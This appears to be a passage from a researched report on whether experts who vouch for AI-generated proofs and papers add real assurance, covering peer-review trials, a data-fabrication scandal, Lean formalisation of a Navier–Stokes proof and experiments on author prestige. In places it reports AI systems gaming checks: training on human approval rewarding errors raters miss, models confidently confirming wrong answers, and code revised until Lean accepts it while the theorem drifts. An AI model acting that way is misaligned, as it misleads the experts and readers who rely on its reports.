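The students' confidence also counts against the signal claim. On a scale from 0 to 7, their average confidence in their answers to the card problems was 6.2, although only 14 per cent of answers to the abstract version were correct. Confidence hardly changed with the size of the bonus. Most of these students would presumably have vouched sincerely for their wrong answers, even with a month's income at stake.

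Specialists overestimated how much the larger bonus would improve performance. Enke and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly professional experimental economists, to predict the results, and on average they expected an improvement of about 25 per cent. A reader who trusts a result because its endorser has much to lose may similarly overestimate how much that stake makes the endorser check.

### Reviewers who sign their reports

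Trials of signed peer review come closer to scientific endorsement, because the participants are specialists and they stake their names. At most biomedical journals, authors do not learn who reviewed their paper. In a trial at the *BMJ*, van Rooyen and colleagues (1999) sent each paper to two reviewers and randomly chose one to be identified to the authors. Two editors and the paper's corresponding author then rated the reviews from 1 to 5. Identified reviewers averaged 3.09 and anonymous ones 3.06, a difference that was not significant.

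Walsh and colleagues (2000) got a better result at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. They asked 322 reviewers whether they would sign, and 245 agreed. They included only those 245 and chose at random who would sign. Signed reviews scored 5.5 per cent higher, according to *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*. They were also more courteous and took longer to complete, and reviewers who signed were more likely to recommend publication.

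The two trials may disagree less than they seem to. A gain of 5.5 per cent on the *BMJ* average would be about 0.17 points, and that trial's margin of error allowed for a gain of up to 0.19. The trials also handled reluctant reviewers differently. Walsh and colleagues excluded anyone who objected to signing before they divided the rest into groups. In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers could refuse after learning that the authors would see their names, so those who wrote signed reviews may not have been comparable to those who wrote anonymous ones.

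Evidence from outside these trials is mildly favourable but weaker. *The academic impact of Open Science* cites an analysis of journals from the publisher MDPI in which signed reviews were 15 per cent longer. But reviewers there choose whether to sign, and may be more willing to sign when they have written a long report. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* summarises the design of a more direct test, a 1998 trial by Godlee and colleagues. They sent all reviewers the same paper with deliberately inserted weaknesses, and asked some to sign their reviews and others to remain anonymous. The reviewers who had to sign found no more of the weaknesses than the others.

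Signing had a clearer effect on willingness to review. In the *BMJ* trial, 35 per cent of reviewers declined when the authors would learn their names, compared with 23 per cent when they would stay anonymous. About one in six of those who would have reviewed anonymously therefore refused to sign, and the signed reviews were no better than the anonymous ones. In the model set out earlier, a larger stake can likewise make a scientist decline instead of checking more carefully.

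But the reviewers may have had a different fear from the scientist in the model. A reviewer who criticises a paper under her own name may offend someone who later judges her grant application. In these trials her name went to the authors, who are unlikely to complain if she misses an error. Signing therefore probably added more risk to criticising a paper than to reviewing it carelessly. This would also explain why signed reviewers at the *British Journal of Psychiatry* recommended publication more often, although the *BMJ* trial found no such difference. A mathematician who publicly endorses a proof faces a different risk, because any reader who finds a mistake can blame her for missing it.

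### Co-authors who did not examine the data

In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. In one laboratory study, 101 students reported their own scores on a paid task. In a field study, an insurance company asked 13,488 customers for their cars' mileage, and those who signed at the top appeared to admit to driving about 10 per cent more.

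Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, failed to reproduce the effect in six studies with 5,794 participants. One study closely repeated the first laboratory study with 1,235 people and found practically no difference. Kristal and colleagues, who included all five original authors, noted that they had tested only where people sign, not whether signing matters at all. Their result therefore removes a popular piece of evidence that a small change to a signature can alter behaviour, but it doesn't refute the incentive claim.

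The original paper is a case of scientists endorsing something they had not checked. Kristal and colleagues posted the insurance data, and in August 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated them. In the data, customers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 1,000 or 20,000, and none had driven more than 50,000. Real mileages would cluster around a typical value, so a simple chart would have revealed the problem. Who fabricated the data remains unknown. Dan Ariely, the only author in contact with the insurer, denies doing it, and Data Colada's *Clusterfake* rules out his four co-authors.

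One co-author, Max Bazerman of Harvard, had noticed before publication that the mileage looked too high. According to City Journal's *Inside an Academic Scandal*, he accepted a colleague's explanation that the readings might cover more than a year. BuzzFeed News reported that another colleague showed him the data file, but that he did not examine it himself. Lisa Shu said that the collaboration had begun with "assumed trust". Nina Mazar said in *HBS Professors’ Research Submitted for Retraction Following Allegations of Fraudulent Data* that all five authors should have scrutinised the file more carefully. The journal published its retraction notice on 13 September 2021, nine years after the paper.

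These authors had much to lose, since several were well known for research on honesty and ethics. A check would have taken little effort and had a good chance of success, so lack of skill does not explain why nobody checked. They trusted the source, and the chance of exposure must have seemed low while the data were private. Byrne (2026), reviewing Bazerman's book *Inside An Academic Scandal*, draws two more reasons from it. Co-authors may want to believe an appealing result, and withdrawing from a paper can harm a junior colleague's career. A single notorious case cannot show how often co-authors fail to check, because those who find a problem and quietly abandon the paper leave no public record.

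### Experts with careers at risk

The randomised experiments show that stakes can make people work harder, and that the extra work helps when a mistake is obvious to anyone who looks. This probably holds for experts too, but a specialist may be able to solve, with patience, a problem that a student couldn't solve with any amount of effort. We therefore can't infer from the bonus experiment how much a stake would improve a specialist's checking.

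Laboratory participants also had little time to improve at the task. A scientist who fears for her reputation can spend months learning a technique, ask a colleague about a difficult lemma or write a program to test examples, which may raise her detection rate in ways that an hour-long experiment cannot measure. But Enke and colleagues knew the correct answers, so a student who made a mistake on the question they had selected for payment was certain to lose the bonus. A scientist who endorses an error may never hear of it again. In that respect, the experiment probably exaggerates how strongly a stake of a given size would motivate her.

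Most of these experiments also did not let participants decline to answer, although the peer-review trials suggest that declining is an important response to a stake. A better test would give specialists AI-generated proofs, some with known errors, and decide at random whether to publish each specialist's name beside the verdict. The specialists would have several weeks and could decline to give a verdict. The experimenters would record how long each specialist worked, which errors they found and how many correct proofs they rejected. Refusals would need to be counted separately, because publishing names could make the remaining verdicts more accurate just by discouraging weaker checkers from giving one.

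## Tests of whether experts can find errors in AI-generated work

### Planted errors in peer review

Medical journals have run a simpler version of this test, using papers written by people. In the 1998 trial of signed reviews, Godlee and colleagues introduced eight weaknesses into an accepted paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. On average, the 221 who replied commented on two of the weaknesses. Knowing who had written the paper made no significant difference.

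Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, reported a larger trial at the *BMJ*. They sent 607 reviewers the same three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a training session or worked through a self-taught package.

| Test paper | Errors planted | Average number found | Share found |
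|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2.0 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 major | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 major | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 major | 3.0 | 33% |

Training peer reviewers made little difference to how many errors they found. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) covers ten trials, one of which measured error detection. In that trial, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Cochrane rates this as low-certainty evidence.

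These counts may make reviewers look worse than they are. One reviewer from a *BMJ* experiment later wrote to Times Higher Education that he had told the editors the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three of its fatal flaws, and offered to look for more. The experimenters would have counted him as missing most of the errors, although he had reached the right verdict.

An endorsement depends on whether the expert notices anything serious enough to stop her signing. If a paper has nine major errors and she has a 29 per cent chance of catching each one independently, she will catch at least one 95 per cent of the time. But if a wrong result depends on a single mistake, her chance of catching it is only 29 per cent. In the model's example, a signature from an expert with a 29 per cent detection rate raises the reader's probability that the result is correct from 0.80 to 0.85,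 and at that rate checking is only just worth her time.

Some errors are much easier to find than others. Reviewers in Schroter and colleagues' study most often reported biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60 per cent of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this flaw, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who did not reject the paper.

An expert who puts her name to a major result can also spend far longer on it than a journal reviewer normally does. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts how Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993 and a reviewer then found a significant flaw, which took Wiles another year to fix. The *BMJ* figures are therefore a baseline for ordinary reviewing, and a careful specialist may do much better.

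### When good writing stops being a clue

Confused writing used to help readers with limited time choose which parts of a paper to examine closely. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, told Live Science in early 2026 that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasise the wrong things. He said AI "has broken that signal" because its arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong. Training a model on human approval can make this worse, since it rewards errors that the human raters miss.

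*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes a test in which Abouzaid and colleagues gave the best available AI systems ten questions from mathematicians' own unpublished research. The systems failed on nearly all of them, producing long, well-typeset proofs that were wrong in substance, with no indication that they lacked an answer. AI systems have since proved much harder results, so the failure rate is out of date. The lack of warning signs still matters, because a reader who sees few wrong proofs has less practice in recognising one.

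Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined about 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. They identified AI-assisted papers by comparing the words in each abstract with those in abstracts written before 2023 and in GPT-3.5 rewrites of them. Authors who started using AI posted 36 per cent more papers on arXiv, 53 per cent more on bioRxiv and 60 per cent more on SSRN than similar authors who did not.

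They then measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word. For preprints from 2023 onwards, they used publication in a journal or conference by June 2024 as a rough measure of quality. Preprints with more complex writing were more likely to have been published if they showed no sign of AI assistance, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

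This is good evidence that elaborate prose no longer indicates good research, but weaker evidence that it fools experts. Both measures of quality are reviewers' own decisions. If reviewers rejected the most elaborate AI-assisted papers more often, the prose presumably did not persuade them. They may have seen that the research was weak, or just disliked the style. Neither measure can detect errors that reviewers missed, because a wrong paper that passed review counts as a good one.

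Kusumegi and colleagues also say that their detector is imperfect, that they cannot show AI caused the differences, and that their data predate more capable reasoning models. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) looked at 69,209 health informatics articles in PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, and concluded that AI assistance was not simply a marker of lower quality. The two findings are compatible because PubMed mostly indexes papers that have passed review, while many of the preprints had not.

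Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors to rely more on authors' reputations and institutions if they can no longer judge a manuscript partly by its prose. Authors' names would then have more influence because prose had become less informative, even if the authors were no better at finding errors than before.

### Experts who already knew the question

An expert should spot the flaws in a polished paper more easily if she has already worked on the same problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. An author of the original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference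 reviewer would.

Both graders rejected the papers, one scoring 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They complained of hand-picked data, unclear writing and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. One agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal workings to detect a change in its data and, when these failed, concluded that no such method would work. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got similar results.

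Experts can therefore catch bad AI-generated research, at least when conditions favour them. These graders had spent months on the question. They also knew that an AI had written the paper, and they might have preferred their own approach, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. A more basic problem is that both papers were poor. Someone who automatically rejected all AI-written work would have given the same verdicts, so the study cannot show how often experts would miss a subtle error or reject sound work.

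Ordinary reviewers have less chance of spotting such problems. NeurIPS asks them to examine a paper's main arguments, but not to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021 its organisers had two committees judge the same submissions, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process were repeated.

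AI-generated papers had passed this kind of review by 2025. One of three papers by Sakana AI's system, AI Scientist-v2, scored above the acceptance threshold of a conference workshop. A paper by another system, Zochi, reached the main proceedings of a language-processing conference, with some human help preparing the manuscript. These cases do not give a miss rate either, because an accepted paper may be correct, and developers can submit many papers and announce only the successes.

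Evaluations of Sakana's system from 2025 are now of little use for predicting which faults an expert should expect. The agents in the 2026 study reviewed the literature, debugged their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Code that crashes is much easier to notice than an experiment that runs perfectly but tests the wrong thing. As AI systems make fewer mistakes in carrying out research, experts will need to spend more of their effort judging whether it was worth doing that way.

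### AI systems as checkers

Experts can also ask another AI system to look for errors. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents' built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but it listed the most damaging faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both final papers were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the stricter AI reviewers were recognising poor quality or would have rejected any paper.

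Tests on mathematics suggest that an AI judge can find a fatal error and still not give it enough weight. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared human and AI grading of university-level proofs. In one case, GPT-5.2 Pro noticed that a proof about graphs omitted a necessary assumption. AI judges often identified such flaws and then awarded generous partial credit. Partial credit may be reasonable for a student's work, but a reader who wants to rely on a theorem needs to know whether the proof is valid.

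*GTBench* (2026) had human experts and an AI judge assess answers to problems in graph theory. Their agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On one set of problems, the judge put GPT-5's overall accuracy at 82 per cent and the experts put it at 81. But they sometimes disagreed about what was wrong with an answer, and the judge seemed to struggle with subtle errors in definitions.

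Experts can at least measure an AI judge's false alarms by checking the proofs it flags. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 AI-generated proofs as wrong, and two of the paper's authors confirmed that 26 were. The judge had wrongly faulted the other three for omitting a case that a longer human proof included. About 90 per cent of its flags were therefore correct, a rate that would make it a useful assistant.

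That figure does not measure how many wrong proofs the judge let through. The two experts also examined 18 of the 371 proofs that the judge had classified as taking a different route from the human version. Even if all 18 were sound, the sample is so small that an error rate of 15 per cent among the 371 would still be plausible. An endorser who examines only the passages that an AI checker flags cannot have a higher detection rate than the checker.

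Asking a model to check its own answer may not help. In the single case study in *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), AI systems gave an incorrect formula with complete confidence and then confirmed it when asked to verify it. A specialist who treated the confirmation as an independent check would have become more confident in the formula without any new evidence for it.

### What Lean certified about Navier–Stokes

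Lean removes much of this uncertainty about the logic of a proof. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 is the most prominent example. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. Another AI model then took 17 hours to formalise the result.

According to the theorem, a fluid can start at rest, move under a smoothly varying force, and develop a singularity in finite time. At a singularity, an infinitesimally small part of the fluid begins to flow infinitely fast. Lean certified that the theorem, as stated in the code, follows from the code's definitions and the accepted axioms. Anyone can rerun the check, which, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* (2026), removes the need to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics.

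That is true of the logic, but someone still has to check that the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians wanted. For example, The Next Web treated it as an open question whether a singularity produced under an applied force met the terms of the Millennium Prize, and took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of doubt. But OpenAI says it proved two of the statements in the official problem, and Quanta Magazine explains that the official version allows a force if it is smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, said he was thrilled that the problem was solved.

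Lean could not have settled this question, because it would also have certified a theorem in which the force was irregular, and that theorem would not have solved the problem. Earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, on which OpenAI's solution drew, had fallen short because its force was irregular. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) still said that the problem "may finally have been resolved".

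Checking a formal statement includes checking its definitions, which can behave in unexpected ways. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example in which a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution, and then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1). If the equation always has a solution, no such *n* exists and *r* is undefined. But the Lean function that finds the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. In the code, *n* is then 0 and *r* is 1, so Lean accepts a theorem about *r* even though *r* is undefined in the textbook.

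Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can recognise every case of this kind. This is a reason not to rely entirely on AI to translate mathematics, but the result concerns all possible texts, so a specialist can still determine whether one particular statement means what it should.

Experts caught mistranslated statements in a project by Meta. In spring 2026 the company said its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into 45,000 verified Lean declarations. It had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the code meant the same as the books. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Lean users quickly disputed the claim. One of them, Jack McCarthy, examined a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements, and said he could not find one without a fatal error. This suggests that people who know both Lean and the subject can find serious errors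 in statements that AI checkers have approved, though it does not measure how often they do.

Some invented numbers illustrate how Lean changes what an endorser contributes. Suppose that 80 per cent of results are correct. Of the wrong ones, 90 per cent contain a false step and the rest prove a different theorem from the one claimed. A specialist working without Lean catches 30 per cent of the false steps and 80 per cent of the misstated theorems, which is 35 per cent of all wrong results. Her signature therefore raises the reader's probability that a result is correct from 0.80 to 0.86. If the code passes Lean, false steps are ruled out, and the probability is about 0.976 before she reads the statement. If she then reads it and finds nothing wrong, the probability rises to 0.995.

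However, the calculation may overstate how much Lean helps, because an AI system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it may change the theorem. More of the wrong results would then come from code that misstates the claim, and readers would depend more on whoever compared the two.

### A written proof that Lean never checked

Even if the code states the right theorem, it may prove it with a different argument from the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a false proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 instead of 1 when *x* is 0. They asked the model to turn the proof into Lean code that would pass. It found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and wrote a valid proof of its own, so the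 code is sound even though the proof it was given is wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues document two mismatches between the written proof and the code in the Navier–Stokes work. One is in a lemma that bounds the size of the solution of an auxiliary equation and its first *m* derivatives. The written lemma uses *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest theorems in the code need *m* + 5, so the code proves something weaker than the paper claims. The difference arises because the two arguments sum different infinite series.

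The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure, which the proof uses in showing that two solutions must have the same velocity. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The code's bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and a reader cannot recover the paper's bound from it. The code reaches its bound by a substantially different argument.

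Both mismatches are in intermediate steps. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they say it needs the same peer review as any other proof. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked only one of them, and people still need to check the other.

An endorser who says "the proof is correct" could mean either of these, and a reader may not realise they differ. The difference matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a good deal to a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives, because the matching code does not guarantee that version of the lemma.

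People had to compare the paper and the code closely to find the mismatches, work that Bastounis and colleagues describe as delicate and very time-consuming. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about each passage, it described the discrepancy in a little over three minutes. But they had told it which passage worried them, so this does not show that it would have found the same problems unprompted. They also warn that such comparisons will get harder as formalisations grow, citing Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines of code.

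### Research without a proof checker

Most scientific claims cannot be written as theorems. A biologist's result depends on whether someone labelled the samples correctly and the instrument was working, and a field study depends on who agreed to take part. A program can only examine the record of these events.

Software can still check part of an empirical paper by rerunning its analysis. This catches calculation errors but does not show that the data are sound or support the conclusion. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues supplied code to reproduce every result in their two papers, but the original researchers rejected both. A correct analysis of the insurance data described earlier would have reproduced the published effect, because the mileages themselves were fabricated.

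The errors that reviewers miss also tend to be ones that would be hard for software to detect. Schroter and colleagues say that errors about a study's context are especially likely to be missed. Recognising these requires knowing what other researchers have done and how the world outside the paper works. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could flag inconsistent methods and assess novelty, but are unsure whether this would help editors or create new problems.

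A specialist who vouches for an AI-generated experimental paper has weaker grounds for doing so than one who vouches for a theorem after reading its Lean statement. Even if she reads the methods, examines the raw data and reruns the analysis, she may miss an error that would be obvious to someone who had been in the laboratory. Repeating the experiment would be a much stronger check, but it can take months, and few people do it before endorsing someone else's result.

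## Experiments on how much readers trust a result because of the name on it

A weak check does little harm if readers know it was weak. The danger is that they keep trusting a scientist's name after she has stopped checking, which they have little chance of noticing. In the model's example, 9 per cent of the results she signs are wrong if she checks them and catches 60 per cent of errors, and 20 per cent are wrong if she doesn't check. If other people expose one in twenty of those errors, readers would expect to hear of about two errors in 500 endorsements if she checked and five if she didn't. Hardly anyone endorses 500 results, so readers must judge a name mostly by other things, such as fame. Experimenters have measured the effect of that judgement by changing the name on a piece of work and leaving the work as it was.

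### One manuscript under two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a real submission to a finance journal. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had 54,000 citations on Google Scholar and Inoua had 42. The journal's editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and they were randomly assigned to see Smith's name, Inoua's or none. Nobody had posted the paper online, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it.

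In the main comparison, the invitation left out the author, and reviewers saw a name only on the manuscript, after agreeing to review it.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua (novice) | 101 | 65.4% | 24.8% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith (laureate) | 102 | 22.6% | 18.6% | 58.8% |

Because the text was identical, its quality cannot explain these differences. The name changed reviewers' judgment of the paper. Roughly 20 per cent of those who saw Inoua's name agreed that the data supported the conclusions, compared with about 35 per cent who saw no name and nearly 60 per cent who saw Smith's. Reviewers had no reason to flatter Smith, because the authors never learned who had reviewed the paper. Reviewers with more citations were influenced by the name just as much.

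Other groups saw a name in the invitation itself, which let Huber and colleagues measure attention separately. Of those who replied, 38.5 per cent agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 30.7 per cent when it named nobody and 28.5 per cent when it named Inoua. The last two figures did not differ significantly. The famous name therefore attracted more reviewers, as well as more favourable reviews. Extra reviewers could raise the exposure rate, but not if the name also makes them less critical.

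This experiment used one manuscript in one field, and the reviewers knew they were in a study, though not what it was testing. In the 1998 trial with planted weaknesses, knowing who had written the paper did not significantly change how many weaknesses reviewers found. A name may have more effect on how seriously reviewers take a fault than on whether they notice it.

Prestige of other kinds has had mixed effects. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists from six disciplines to rate abstracts. They varied the author's country and university, and found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings. But *The present and future of peer review* describes a computing conference at which reviewers who could see names and affiliations were more likely to favour papers from famous authors,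 top universities and top companies. If that is typical, a company that lists only itself as the author of a proof may get some of the trust that readers give to an eminent person.

### Names hidden behind "et al."

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops the protocols that run the internet. Anyone can propose a new one, and in the early 2000s an email announced each proposal. When submissions piled up before a meeting, clerks sometimes typed "et al." instead of listing every author. Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) realised in *What's in a (Missing) Name?* that this had removed some prominent names from the announcements for reasons unrelated to the merits of the work.

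Simcoe and Waguespack counted an author as prominent if he or she had ever chaired an IETF working group, a job resembling that of a journal editor. Proposals sent in during a rush might have fared worse even if no names had been hidden, so they compared the effect of hiding a chair's name with the effect of hiding less prominent names.

About 7 per cent of the 3,719 proposals from individuals reached publication. Having a chair as an author raised the chance by 10 percentage points if the email showed the chair's name, but hiding the name removed 6.6 of those points. The draft's estimate is therefore that two thirds of the advantage came from the name in the email. *Status, Quality, and Attention*, the version published in 2011, puts the share at up to three quarters. The draft's estimate depends heavily on 127 proposals in which the chair's name was hidden.

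The effect is surprisingly large, since anyone who opened the proposal could see all the authors on its front page. Simcoe and Waguespack attribute much of it to attention. The IETF received about 80 manuscripts a week, averaging 23 pages each, and few people could have read them all. Proposals by chairs came up on more mailing lists when the email showed the chair's name. This discussion could help the authors improve a proposal, or simply encourage them not to abandon it.

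Hiding a name had no effect on proposals from working groups, which often commissioned the proposals and scrutinised them more. Simcoe and Waguespack conclude that names matter most when attention is scarce. But anyone who read a proposal closely would have seen the authors' names on its front page, so leaving them out of the email could hardly have made a difference. The finding therefore doesn't show that close readers ignore names, and Huber's reviewers were influenced by them even though they had agreed to assess the whole paper.

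### A sensible shortcut or a bias

Readers may be sensible to defer to names. If prominent people produce better work on average, a name is useful evidence for anyone who can't judge the work perfectly. Huber's experiment gives some support to this view, because reviewers who saw no name divided almost evenly on whether to reject the paper. Each reviewer therefore had reason to doubt their own judgement and give some weight to a laureate's record.

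The other interpretation is that readers hold prominent people to a lower standard. Huber's reviewers also rated the paper's organisation, figures and tables higher when it carried Smith's name. Reviewers can see these features on the page, so they have little need to infer their quality from the author's past work. The higher ratings look more like a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to others.

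Using an author's reputation to judge a paper can be sensible, but it can mislead if several people do it. An editor who can see Smith's name wants to know what a reviewer thinks of the paper apart from the name. If the reviewer's verdict already reflects the name, the editor counts Smith's reputation twice.

Huber's experiment can't show which reading is right, because nobody had an independent measure of how good the paper was. Simcoe and Waguespack tried to use citations as such a measure. If chairs faced a lower standard, more of their weak proposals would be published, and other people should later cite their published proposals less. Later IETF documents cited chairs' proposals more than other proposals, and American patents cited both about equally often. The results for academic journals were inconclusive, though one analysis found slight evidence of a lower standard for chairs. Simcoe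 and Waguespack tentatively concluded that names were a useful guide to quality.

They were right to be tentative. IETF members may cite a document because they respect its author. A few outstanding proposals by chairs could also raise the average enough to hide many poor ones. And if a visible name attracts comments that improve the work, the name becomes a guide to quality partly because people treated it as one. This can happen with a protocol, but comments can't change whether a theorem is true.

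The two studies also provide little evidence on whether readers respond to reputational stake. Smith has far more credibility to lose than Inoua, but he also has a much longer record of good work. When Simcoe and Waguespack considered past publications and chairmanship together, the effect of a visible name came from the publications, as expected if readers care about competence. However, the two measures were so closely related that the study cannot establish which one readers used.

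More importantly, the names in both studies belonged to authors, so neither study can show whether readers respond in the same way to an endorser's name. A laureate's record is evidence that he can produce good economics, and he presumably used that ability in writing the paper. A laureate who vouches for an AI-generated proof contributes only his ability to judge it, which may be much weaker. Readers who respond to both names in the same way would be crediting the endorser with a kind of work he had not done. This is the worry behind the complaint that such endorsements rest on borrowed reputation.

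### When people learn that AI was involved

Readers do not always give a person credit for standing behind AI-assisted work. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people lose trust in someone who discloses using AI. The result held in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Rewording the disclosure or making it mandatory did not prevent the loss of trust. Schilke and Reimann found that the loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

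In one of Schilke and Reimann's experiments, described by Glessmer (2025), students trusted a teacher less if the teacher admitted grading a test with AI than if the teacher mentioned a teaching assistant or said nothing. Glessmer also quotes the finding that people trusted someone who disclosed AI use even less than an AI system doing the same task alone. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to the person's role becoming unclear. If they are right, a mathematician who says that a model wrote a proof and that she checked it might not lose trust, because her role is clear. They did not test this case, and they measured trust in people rather than belief in scientific results.

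Hiding AI use is also risky, since the University of Arizona reports that people lose even more trust in someone whose AI use is discovered later. But someone who discloses it loses trust immediately, while someone who hides it loses trust only if found out. The incentive to disclose is therefore weaker than for retractions, where authors who reported their own errors seemed to keep their standing. How much trust is lost may depend on what the disclosure contains. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, found that not every disclosure reduces trust and that the level of detail matters.

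Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed machine-learning abstracts to 69 people, most of whom had doctorates or were working towards them. A person had written some of the abstracts, a language model had written others, and the rest were human abstracts that the model had edited. Participants who did not know the source identified it correctly in 35 of 98 cases, about the rate expected from guessing. They mistook 20 of the 33 fully AI-generated abstracts for purely human work.

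Other participants knew the source. The table gives average trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Source of the abstract | Readers who did not know the source | Readers who knew the source |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Human only | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |

Readers who knew the source trusted the AI-only abstracts almost the same amount as readers who didn't, but they trusted human-written abstracts more. Readers may therefore give credit for human involvement that they cannot detect in the text. This evidence is only suggestive, because the reported tests compare each average with a neutral score of zero, not one group of readers with the other. Akpinar and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model far weaker than the systems behind the proofs of 2026, and no named person vouched for any of the abstracts.

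Experts had similar difficulty in a randomised trial by Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Accepted with Minor Revisions*. Authors edited AI-generated and human-written abstracts for an imaginary conference, and reviewers who did not know the source accepted both at similar rates. When readers can tell so little from the text, they have more reason to rely on what they hear about the people behind it.

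### What readers mean by human validation

In May and June 2025, the journal *Astronomy & Astrophysics* surveyed its authors about publishing. *A&A community survey on the future of scientific publishing* (Alves, Kučinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports, without giving a percentage, that most respondents welcomed AI for editing language and debugging code but rejected AI-generated scientific content "without human validation". Only 2,944 of the 28,787 people contacted replied, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to do so. The survey took place a year before OpenAI published its proof on unit distances, so astronomers may think differently now.

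A scientist could claim to have validated a paper after rerunning its analysis, reading it through or merely finding its conclusions plausible. The survey does not show which of these would have satisfied respondents. They did care about the ability of the people who check, since their main worries about peer review were reviewers' expertise and fairness, not speed. They presumably want expertise from someone who publicly vouches for an AI's work as well as from an anonymous referee, but a famous name may make them less likely to ask about it.

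Readers may also have to ask for details that endorsers don't think to offer. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026), a study of 727 people, found that readers considered disclosure of AI use more necessary than writers did. Letting AI take the lead made disclosure seem more necessary to readers but less necessary to writers. An endorser who left most of the work to a model might similarly see little need to explain how small her part was.

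None of these experiments varied whether a named expert had approved an AI-generated result, or whether readers were told that she had checked it or only that she had signed it. They therefore don't show whether readers who trust a signature assume that the expert checked the result or would trust her name anyway. Researchers could test this by showing people the same AI-generated proof under the same specialist's name and varying only what she says she did. One group would be told that she had followed every step, another that she had compared the Lean statement with the claim, and a third that she had read only the abstract. If all three groups trusted the proof equally, they would be responding to her name rather than to her checking.

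## Case reports from 2026: experts vouching for AI-generated proofs

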